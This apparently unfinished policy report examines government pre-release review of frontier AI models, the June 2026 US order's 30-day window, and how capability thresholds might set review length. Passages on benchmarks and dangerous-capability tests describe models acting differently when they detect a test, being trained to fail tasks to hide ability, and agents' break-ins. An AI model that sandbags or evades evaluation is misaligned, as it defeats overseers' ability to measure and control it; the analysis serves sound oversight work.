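# Government review of AI models before release: how long it should take and whether it should grow with capability

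## What pre-release review is and what governments do now

Pre-release review is the examination of an artificial intelligence (AI) model by or for a government before the developer releases it to outside users. The review period is the calendar time between the government's first access to the model and the earliest date of release. Governments review frontier models, which are general-purpose models that are among the most capable at the time. Such a model may give many people at once an ability that few had before, such as finding and exploiting flaws in widely used software. The United Kingdom and the United States set up public bodies to test these models only in November 2023. In June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order under which developers may give the US government up to 30 days with a model before they share it more widely.

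### From training to release

A developer makes a model in stages. In pre-training, which can run for months on many thousands of chips, the model learns to predict text and other data. In further training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions, use software tools, work through long problems and refuse certain requests. Engineers save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints. Towards the end, the developer measures what the model can do and adds safeguards to limit harm from it: refusal training, filters against misuse, monitoring, and protection of the files that hold the model's parameters.

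By then the company's own staff are often using the model for research and other work. This use, called internal deployment, can begin long before any customer hears of the model. The developer may then give outside users access in stages, which is called staged release. For example, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that in April 2026 the developer Anthropic announced it would give its Mythos model to selected partners first, so that they could strengthen their defences against cyberattack before the technology spread. A developer can also publish the model's parameters. Anyone can then download and alter such an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it.

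A government can review a model at several of these points. Testing an early checkpoint leaves plenty of time, but later training can add abilities that the testers never saw. A nearly finished version is close to what customers will get, but each day of testing may delay the release by a day. After release, testers can study how people use the model. That helps with the next model but comes too late for an open-weight one, which can't be recalled.

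Refusal training hides some of what a model can do, so developers frequently give testers copies with safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

Pre-release review does not by itself cover internal deployment. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes internal deployment as a known blind spot in earlier proposals for governing AI, one that became pressing after an unreleased model played a part in that summer's break-ins by OpenAI's agents.

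### Notice, testing, delay and refusal

The press and politicians use the word "review" for four different government powers. A right to notice lets the government learn that a model exists and what its developer has learned about it. A right to test gives the government's own experts access to the model so they can run their own experiments. A power of delay lets the government postpone the release, and a power of refusal lets it forbid the release. A review is an approval if its outcome decides whether the model may be released, and otherwise it only provides information.

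A government can hold one of these powers without the others. If officials can test a model but not delay its release, the developer can still release it the day after they find something alarming. Under a pure waiting period, officials can delay release but not refuse it, so the developer can release the model when the period ends, whatever the tests found.

The length of the review period therefore matters in different ways depending on the government's powers. If the government can only test models, it is requesting the time, so the period has to be short enough for developers to accept. If it can delay a release, the period is binding, and each unnecessary day costs the developer a day of sales. If it can refuse a release, much depends on whether the developer may release the model when officials miss the deadline or must wait for their decision.

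| Power | What the government may do | Under the US order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Learn that a model exists and what it can do | Voluntary: a developer may ask whether its model is covered |
| Testing | Run its own tests on the model | Voluntary: access for up to 30 days |
| Delay | Hold back the release date | None |
| Refusal | Forbid the release | None: a clause rules out mandatory licensing |

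The table gives the legal position, but a company may still find it hard to refuse a request from a government that buys its products and can regulate it. This is why Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, whom Nolan quotes, speaks of a "de facto licensing regime". Conner (2026) uses almost the same phrase in the title of *The Many Open Questions*.

### The testing bodies

The main civilian tester in the United States is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Department of Commerce turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it within NIST, the department's standards agency. The latest name uses "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence" and made official by executive order in September 2026. Reports from before that autumn call the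 office CAISI.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's mandate as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The mandate does not let the center delay or refuse a release, or compel a developer to submit a model. The center also rests on administrative action rather than statute. A bill text that the House Science Committee (2026) printed in June would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" at NIST by statute.

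The center was testing unreleased models before the June order. By May 2026, when it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so the new ones brought the total to five developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

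The UK counterpart is the AI Security Institute, which the government founded as the AI Safety Institute at its November 2023 summit and renamed in 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and tests models by agreement with their developers. Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute* lists the other members of an international network formed in May 2024: Japan, France, Germany, Italy, Singapore, South Korea, Australia, Canada and the European Union. Unlike the British and American institutes, the EU's AI Office also enforces a law, the AI Act.

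Under the June order, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, now decides which models are dangerous enough for the new review. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

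### The order of 2 June 2026

Most of Executive Order 14409 concerns the defence of government and private computer systems. Section 3 of the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers the review. In that section, Trump gave a group of agencies led by the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to complete two tasks, in consultation with the Commerce Department and several White House offices.

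One task was to build a classified benchmarking process that measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn where the threshold is or how close its model came to it. Because the criterion considers only cyber capabilities, the order as worded would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking, although CAISI could examine it under its own agreements.

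The other task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. The order does not say who counts as a developer and sets no minimum size or computing power. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for "up to 30 days" before it plans to share the model with "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The government's access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.

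"Up to" makes 30 days a maximum, so a developer that gives the government access on Monday and sends the model to its trusted partners on Friday has complied. No provision requires it to wait for the results. The period ends when sharing with trusted partners begins, and public release may come much later. Many summaries omit both points and give the period as 30 days before release.

Suppose a developer gives the government access on 1 March, uses the full 30 days, and then lets its partners work with the model for, say, six weeks. The partners get the model on 31 March, and the public gets it on 12 May, 72 days after the government first saw it. A developer that skips the partner stage could release to everyone on 31 March, six weeks earlier, and still comply fully with the same order.

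The partner stage also shows that the review period is for more than testing models. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, and had the Treasury set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute patches. Semafor argues that the review's real use is to give the US government a head start on what is coming, in both cyber offence and defence, since nobody can yet certify a model as safe. If that is right, the time needed depends at least as much on how fast defenders can repair their systems as on how fast testers can work.

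Under clause 3(c), nothing in the section shall be taken to authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models. This prevents an agency from citing the section as its authority for a licence, but it does not bind Congress, and a later order could replace it. Under another clause, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so if officials asked for a 31st day, a developer could decline but could not sue under the order.

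### How 90 days became 30

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May but postponed it because he did not like "certain aspects" of it, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. Mitchell adds that the postponement reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, and other technology leaders. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Trump did not want the federal government to slow innovation, and Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* cites concern that the order could harm US competitiveness.

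The draft allowed the government up to 90 days. Some in industry had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. With the same six weeks for partners as in the example above, a 14-day period starting on 1 March would put public release on 26 April, and a 90-day period on 11 July.

The evidence suggests that the May draft would not have made the review compulsory, though accounts differ. Talk of compulsion came earlier that month. Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*, drawing on the New York Times, described early discussions of a government review process. The Hill cited a Politico report that the White House had floated a "vetting regime" in which companies would have to take part.

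The draft that Politico published on 22 May, the day after the cancelled signing, probably already made review voluntary. An editor's note in Pompilio (2026), *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, describes the signed order as nearly identical to that draft. BGR found two notable differences: the cut from 90 days to 30, and the addition of the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the agencies must consult. A switch from compulsory to voluntary review would have been a far larger change than either, so BGR would probably have mentioned it.

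So the version that Trump declined to sign was very likely already voluntary. He never said which aspects he disliked, and the 90-day period may not have been the only one, but its length is the main difference between that version and the one he signed twelve days later.

### The framework of August 2026

Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that, according to a White House official, the agencies finished the framework by their 1 August deadline. On 4 August officials briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few other companies on it. The White House has not published the document, so outsiders know about it from people who attended or heard about the briefings.

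Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account. In the version its sources described, a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". This does not quite match the June order, whose only criterion is cyber capability. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) still describes the tests as cybersecurity assessments, though the reported wording would allow other kinds. Officials from various parts of the administration take part in the review, and no single agency is in charge.

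In August, officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. The June order still lets a developer approach the government about a model "under development", but the August preference moves the main test to the end of the developer's schedule, when a delay would hurt the developer most.

The framework excludes open-weight models, including those from Chinese developers, as The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported. Because the framework is voluntary, the exemption removes an invitation to submit models rather than a duty. It still matters to companies because some customers may come to prefer models that the government has reviewed, and developers of open-weight models told Nolan that they did not know whether they could submit theirs. The exemption may not last, since officials said at the same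 briefings that they were considering an extension to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. The government can also still test these models after release. CAISI, for example, assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June.

Under one provision reported by Axios, "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days, and the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Nolan takes this to mean that the developer's staff would have to stop or restrict their use of the model while the government examined it. If he is right, the review would also restrict internal deployment, and a company that uses its newest model to build the next one would lose up to a month of that work.

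A narrower reading is possible. The June order requires protection against insider risk when the government has access to a model, and the limits may apply only to the copy under review and to whoever handles it. Knowing which reading is right requires checking the text. A longer period would mainly delay a developer's sales under the narrower reading, while under Nolan's each added day would also slow its research.

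### From the September accord to December 2026

The framework was in use by September. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had submitted its Astra model and the process had been "productive". CBS News noted that neither the companies nor the administration has to disclose results or even participation. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner listed what remained unclear, including whether it bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. By early December, no change to the 30 days or the open-weight exemption had become public.

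On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState, reproduces the text, which contains four commitments. Each company will run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment, and that keep the models from breaking into other systems. It will also have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent external auditor, and give oversight to an independent board committee.

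RedState lists leaders of eight companies as signatories. The White House named six when it met them on 3 December to discuss progress: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. At the meeting, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

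The accord differs from the review because its four commitments give the government none of the four powers. No official receives a model, and no release date depends on an auditor's findings. The accord is broader in one respect, since its controls apply during training, when developers have nothing to do under the June order. It is voluntary, and the administration has not explained how it will check compliance, as the Associated Press reported in November in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

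The same article describes a shift in who directs the testing, with decisions about frontier models moving towards the White House and the national security agencies. CAISSI's formal mandate was still that of a technical body within the Commerce Department, but Trump had put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, and two former officials told the agency that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

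Congress may move oversight of frontier models into a civilian federal framework. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which would make that change. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. They also report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of models that carry a catastrophic risk. The June order gives the government no such power to delay or refuse a release. The administration's stated view is the opposite of the group's. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in August that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours of completing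 its own process.

### One period or several

The June order sorts models into only two groups. Models below the NSA's threshold have no review period, and models above it have one of up to 30 days, however far above it they are. Nothing public about the August framework adds another group. The order includes no explanation for the 30-day limit, which falls between the 14 days some companies wanted and the 90 days in the draft.

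A single review period for all frontier models is simple to plan around, and officials can apply it without arguing over how capable a model is. But it sets the same maximum review time for a model that can barely assist a hacker and one that can break into a company unaided, although the more capable model may take longer to test and do more damage if testers miss something. Yet defenders may also need the more capable model soonest, and delaying it may help a foreign rival most. Whoever sets the period, in a voluntary framework or a statute, has to decide whether it should rise with capability and, if so, by how much and how to measure capability.

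## Sorting models by capability

A review period can grow with capability only if officials can tell how capable a model is before the review ends. They would sort models into capability levels based on what each model can do, such as how much of a cyberattack it can carry out unaided. A capability threshold is the measured point at which a model passes from one level to the next. Officials could use six kinds of measure to set these thresholds.

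| Measure | What it records | When officials could have it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations spent on training | Before training starts, as a plan | Almost nothing, since developers keep records |
| Perplexity | How well the model predicts unfamiliar text | During pre-training, at any checkpoint | Low: one pass over a fixed text |
| Public benchmarks | Scores on published questions and tasks | Near the end of training | Low to moderate |
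| Combined indices | One score from many benchmarks | Often only after release | Low once the benchmark results exist |
| Time horizon | Length of task the model can complete | Near the end of training | High: skilled people must do the tasks first |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Ability to do specific harmful things | Last, on a nearly finished model | Highest: specialists and secure test systems |

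Officials can get figures for a model's compute and perplexity early, but learn little from them about how dangerous the model is. Tests for dangerous capabilities measure this more directly, but their results come last.

### Training compute

Lawmakers have mostly sorted models by compute. Under the EU's AI Act, a model above 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" (European Commission, *Article 51*), and its developer takes on extra duties to manage systemic risk. The developer can contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no such risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the same category.

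California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Both laws use compute to help decide who has duties, but neither ties a waiting period to it.

The advantage of sorting models by compute is that governments get early notice. A developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of a model reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that training takes considerable planning, including allocating computing power in advance. A government could use this notice to book testers and secure systems.

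De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls compute a screen rather than a definition of risk. A developer can arrange its training to stay under a compute threshold, better algorithms can produce the same capability with less compute, and training that uses little compute late in the process can change what a model does.

Researchers disagree about how quickly better algorithms make a fixed compute threshold outdated. The post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the compute needed for a given ability may fall 60-fold a year. A commenter thought the post's estimates were too high but agreed that 3-fold a year was too low. At 3-fold, a developer that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 10²⁵ two years later. At 60-fold, it would need less than 2 × 10²⁴ after one year, and its model would fall below both the EU's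 and California's thresholds.

Both laws count the compute used for later training as well as for the original run. SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* adds the compute used to make synthetic training data. Developers therefore can't avoid the laws by splitting one large run into several small ones. But a minor update's total also includes all the compute used for the model it came from, so total compute can separate frontier models from the rest without showing whether a new one is a small update or a major advance.

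Outsiders also struggle to check how much computation went into training a model. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* states that no current model exceeds 10²⁶ operations, while Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that xAI's Grok 3 does. A government reviewing a model would need the developer's own records.

### Benchmarks and combined indices

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Anyone with access to a model can run most public benchmarks in hours or days. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that within months models reach top scores on tests that their designers expected to stay hard for years. The best scores on Epoch AI's *GPT-5 mini* page include 96% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and 100% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. If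 two new models both score 99% on a benchmark, officials can't use those scores to decide which one should wait longer.

Scores can also rise without the model becoming more capable in general, when test questions leak into training data or developers train on tasks that closely resemble the test. Leech, an AI researcher, guessed with low confidence that general improvement made up about a fifth of apparent progress in 2025.

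Developers now inflate scores because high scores attract customers. If high scores meant a longer review, some developers would want low scores on the government's tests. They could get them by running the model with plain prompts, few attempts and no software tools. Elicitation is the testers' term for getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools and further training. Officials who rely on a developer's own scores have to trust that the developer did this well.

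A combined index merges many benchmarks into one number, so no single leaked or saturated test dominates it. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but its uncertainty is often larger than the difference between neighbouring models. Epoch AI scored GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) at 155.1, with a range of 153.0 to 157.2, and GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) at 156.2, with a range of 153.7 to 159.7. A threshold at 156 would put these models in different levels even though their ranges mostly overlap.

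An index also averages over many skills, so a model can improve greatly at hacking while its overall score hardly moves. The index's maintainers may also change it. In *The AI progress number*, datamager claims that a new version of one widely used index moved published scores by about 30% on average. That figure needs checking because datamager promotes a rival index, but a rule that refers to an index should still name the version.

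Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic objection that capability has no known scale on which one more unit always means the same improvement, as one more degree does for temperature. Suppose two successive models each gain 5 points on an index, while the length of task they can complete doubles from 4 hours to 8 and then to 16. A rule of one extra day of review per index point adds 5 days each time, while a rule of one extra day per hour of task length adds 4 days and then 8. Nobody can show which rule is right. Officials can avoid most of this problem by sorting models into a few levels, because they then only need to put the models in order.

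### Time horizons and dangerous-capability tests

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The research organisation METR publishes the best-known series, which covers software tasks. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis, 2026) reproduces the version at an 80% success rate. On that measure, a model with a two-hour time horizon completes about four in five tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

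A time horizon, the length of task a model can complete unaided, is easier to interpret than an index score. A model that can work through a two-day software task is more likely to manage a long cyberattack than one that fails after ten minutes. But evaluators need tasks longer than the horizon they want to measure. Adding 20 tasks that each take an expert 40 hours, with three experts attempting each one, would mean paying for 2,400 hours of skilled work before testing any model. Software tasks also reveal little about a model's ability in biology or chemistry. A developer that wanted a low result could limit how long the model works or how much computing power it uses on each attempt.

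In a dangerous-capability test, evaluators measure the harmful ability itself. They may ask a model to find unknown flaws in real software, break into a simulated company network, or help a novice plan laboratory work that has a dangerous use. The classified cyber benchmarks under the June order are tests of this kind. A success is strong evidence that the model has the ability, because the testers have seen the model use it, but a failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because the model might have succeeded with better tools or more attempts.

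Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of being tested. A developer could hide a model's ability by giving testers a weaker checkpoint or training the model to fail certain tasks. Testers can reduce the risk by keeping tasks secret, doing their own elicitation, and checking that the developer releases the version they tested.

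### Perplexity

In November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure that developers already track in pre-training and could use to set common limits. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity measures how well those probabilities match the text that actually follows. For a text of N tokens, where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, p₂ to the actual second token, and so on:

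log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model gave the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. Their natural logarithms are −0.693, −1.386, −0.223 and −0.916, which add up to −3.219. Dividing by four and changing the sign gives a log-perplexity of 0.80, where 0 would be perfect prediction. The perplexity is e^0.80, or about 2.2, so the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens each time.

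OpenAI measures its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI reports that major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. If its figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means the model's typical probability for the correct token rose from about 40% to 47%.

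Perplexity is attractive for a review because engineers can calculate it at every checkpoint, months before a release. Unlike a count of operations, it also reflects better algorithms. A METR employee quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* prefers it to compute alone for that reason.

The largest gap in sorting models by perplexity is that it misses the effect of training done after pre-training. Zvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they are almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and from models that reason at length before answering. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki accepts that step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity.

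In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, ECI scores still rose about half as fast as the best open-weight scores did overall (range 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this also holds for closed frontier models. If it does, a government that relied on perplexity would miss about half the progress.

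Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, each giving it a total log-probability of −80. If one developer splits the text into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their log-perplexities per token are 0.80 and 0.62, and a threshold of 0.70 would put the two models in different categories.

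Developers could avoid this by dividing by the length of the text in bytes rather than tokens, as Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested. They would also need a common test text. Microsoft could report a directly comparable 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because it splits text the way OpenAI does and has access to OpenAI's test data.

A developer that wanted to stay above a perplexity threshold could use fewer, longer tokens or leave material like the test text out of its training data. It could also stop pre-training early and put more effort into later training, which may be sensible engineering anyway.

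Officials can't judge how dangerous a model is from its score alone, even if the score is honest and comparable. Pachocki expects important new abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He also expects equal gains to matter more as models approach the lowest possible score, which nobody knows. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations. In a review, perplexity would be most useful as advance warning that a developer is training a model well beyond its last one, so that the government can reserve testers.

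### The developers' own levels

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and allows them to use several tiers. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such tiers. OpenAI defines its cyber tiers in its Preparedness Framework (the wording below is from the April 2025 version), and Anthropic defines its chemical and biological tiers in the safety policy that governs its releases.

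| Level | What puts a model there |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High for cyber | It removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI, Critical for cyber | It finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
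| Anthropic, CB-1 | It significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic harm |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | It significantly helps expert-backed teams to make new weapons whose harm could go far beyond past catastrophes |

These definitions name an attacker, a target and an amount of help, so they are much closer to what a government wants to know than any general score. But no single test result is enough to show whether a model "significantly helps" someone. The company decides by weighing its tests, expert opinion and trials with people. It may also act as a precaution. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biology without definitive evidence that the product had reached that level.

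A government could borrow a company's definitions of the levels but should be careful about relying on the company's decision about which level a model has reached. The company is burdened by a higher level and can rewrite the definitions. Levels also don't match across companies. For example, a model can be High for cyber and well below CB-1, or the reverse. To set a review period, officials would need their own levels for each kind of harm. They could then base the period on the highest level the model reaches.

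### Why capability is not the same as risk

Suppose 1,000 people try to use a model for a cyberattack. Without safeguards, 30% of them would succeed, but the developer's filters and monitoring stop 95% of the attempts. That leaves 50 attempts, of which 15 succeed. Another 1,000 people use a weaker open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Only 10% of them succeed, but that is 100 attacks. If capability alone set the review period, the stronger model would get a longer review, even though the weaker one led to more than six times as many successful attacks.

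The order reverses if the safeguards fail. Once someone publishes a reliable way around the filters, the stronger model could lead to 300 attacks. Testers therefore need to know both what a model can do without safeguards and how well the safeguards hold. From what the model can do without them, testers can judge how bad a failure could be and so how thoroughly to test the safeguards.

Risk also depends on what attackers can already get elsewhere. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a general AI model, as well as harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A model may be capable enough to explain a well-known attack as clearly as a textbook, but delaying it protects few people.

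Capability levels are still useful because officials can assess a model's abilities before they know every detail of how the developer will release it. They work better for deciding which tests a model needs than for deciding whether it is safe to release.

### Thresholds as the frontier moves

A fixed threshold covers more models as the industry improves. When OpenAI released GPT-5 mini in August 2025, it ranked fifth of the 136 models that Epoch AI tracked. On a later version of its page, Epoch ranked it 91st of 242, with a score of 146 against 173 for the best model. A government that had set its threshold at 146 in August 2025 would at first have reviewed only a few leading models. By the later date, more than 90 would have needed review, including many that add nothing to what attackers already have.

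A relative threshold avoids this by comparing each model with the best ones available. EU law uses this idea alongside its fixed compute threshold. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* quotes the definition of high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. If a review covered only models within 5 points of the best released model, it would have stopped covering GPT-5 mini long ago.

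A threshold set relative to existing models can let a dangerous model through. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous when a stronger model exists. Developers could also avoid the long review by waiting for a rival to go through it first, then releasing an equally capable model that doesn't exceed the threshold.

Small updates can also add up to a large capability gain without triggering a longer review. Suppose that only a model at least 3 index points above its predecessor gets a longer review, and a developer releases five updates that each add 2 points. The last is 10 points above the starting model, yet none had the longer review. Officials can prevent this by comparing each update with the last model that went through a full review, rather than with the last release.

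The comparison point for a relative threshold can also move during a review. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year, but no later model has led for much more than three months. GPT-5.3 Codex took the lead on 5 February 2026 and lost it to GPT-5.4 Pro 28 days later, before a 30-day review would have ended. Officials would have to fix the comparison point on the day they receive a model, or the model's level could change while they test it.

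Fixed thresholds need regular updates. The European Commission must amend the AI Act's thresholds when technical progress requires it. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it has no power to make them. According to the California State Assembly's *SB 53* analysis, an earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust a definition by regulation, but legislators removed that power.

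A government can combine the two kinds of threshold. An absolute threshold is suited to severe harms, where a model's ability matters regardless of who else has it, and a relative one to deciding whether a model is new enough to need much testing.

### Screening and provisional placement

Officials need to run the full dangerous-capability tests to know a model's level, but they need the level to decide which tests to run and how long the review should last. Sorting saves no time if every model goes through the full tests first. If the developer assigns the level instead, it can choose the one with the shortest review.

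The usual method is to assign a model a provisional level after a short screening test. Before training ends, the developer gives the government its compute plan and perplexity figures so that officials can reserve staff. When a nearly complete model arrives, the testers spend a few days on a small set of secret tasks for each kind of harm. They compare the results with those of the last fully reviewed model and assign a level, which the full tests then confirm or change.

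De Mooy argues that developers should be able to predict before a training run ends whether the government will review the model. She suggests a public screen based on compute or capability, with the detailed tests kept classified. Keeping the tests secret makes it harder to train a model to pass them. Under export controls, the government similarly publishes a performance limit for computer hardware but keeps its assessment methods secret.

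Any screen makes mistakes, and the choice of cut-off affects which kind is more common. Suppose the government screens 100 models, and 20 of them belong in the highest level. With one cut-off, testers correctly place 18 of those 20 in the highest level but also wrongly place 20 of the other 80 there. With a lower cut-off, they correctly place 19 but wrongly place 40. The lower cut-off catches one more dangerous model but sends 20 more harmless ones to the longer review. That may be worthwhile if a missed model could cause a disaster and the testers can release the harmless ones early. It is much harder to defend if every model in the highest level must wait out the full review period.

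Officials need to be able to move a provisionally placed model to a lower tier as well as a higher one. They should count the screening days as part of the review period so that sorting models doesn't make the review longer.

### Three example models

Three hypothetical models illustrate the sorting. The same developer makes all three, keeps their parameters private and gives them the same safeguards, so they differ only in capability. The government compares each with the developer's previous model, which has had a full review. A model reaches the severe-harm threshold if it can break into a simulated, well-defended company network unaided in at least half of its attempts.

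| | Previous model | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Fully reviewed | Small update | Clear advance | Possible severe harm |
| Training compute (operations) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁶ |
| Log-perplexity | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Combined index | 165 | 166 | 170 | 175 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 4 hours | 4.5 hours | 9 hours | Longer than the tests can measure |
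| Short cyber tasks solved, of 40 | 12 | 13 | 21 | 33 |
| Network break-ins, of 5 attempts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Provisional level | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Level 1 is for models with no clear capability gain over the last fully reviewed model. Level 2 is for models with a clear gain that appear to be below the severe-harm threshold. Level 3 is for models that may have crossed that threshold. Only the boundary between levels 1 and 2 depends on comparison with an earlier model.

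Sorting by compute alone would put all three models in the same group, since each is far above both the EU and California thresholds. Model A uses the same pre-trained model as its predecessor, so its perplexity would be 0.76 even if later training had doubled its hacking ability. The testers place it in level 1 because it solved only one more cyber task than its predecessor, a difference that could easily be chance.

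Model B solved nine more tasks than its predecessor but failed all five attempts to break into the network. A model exactly at the severe-harm threshold would succeed half the time, so it would have a 1 in 32 chance (about 3%) of failing all five. That is low enough to place B provisionally in level 2. Model C succeeded once in five attempts. A model at the threshold would have a 6 in 32 chance (about 19%) of succeeding at most once, so the testers can't rule out that C has crossed it.

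These probabilities assume that the attempts are independent and that the testers drew out the model's full ability. If they gave B a badly designed tool, all five failures may have the same cause. The full tests might consist of 40 attempts with better tools. If C succeeded in only 4 of them, it would move down to level 2. If B succeeded in 25, it would move up to level 3 partway through its review.

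## Estimating how long the tests take

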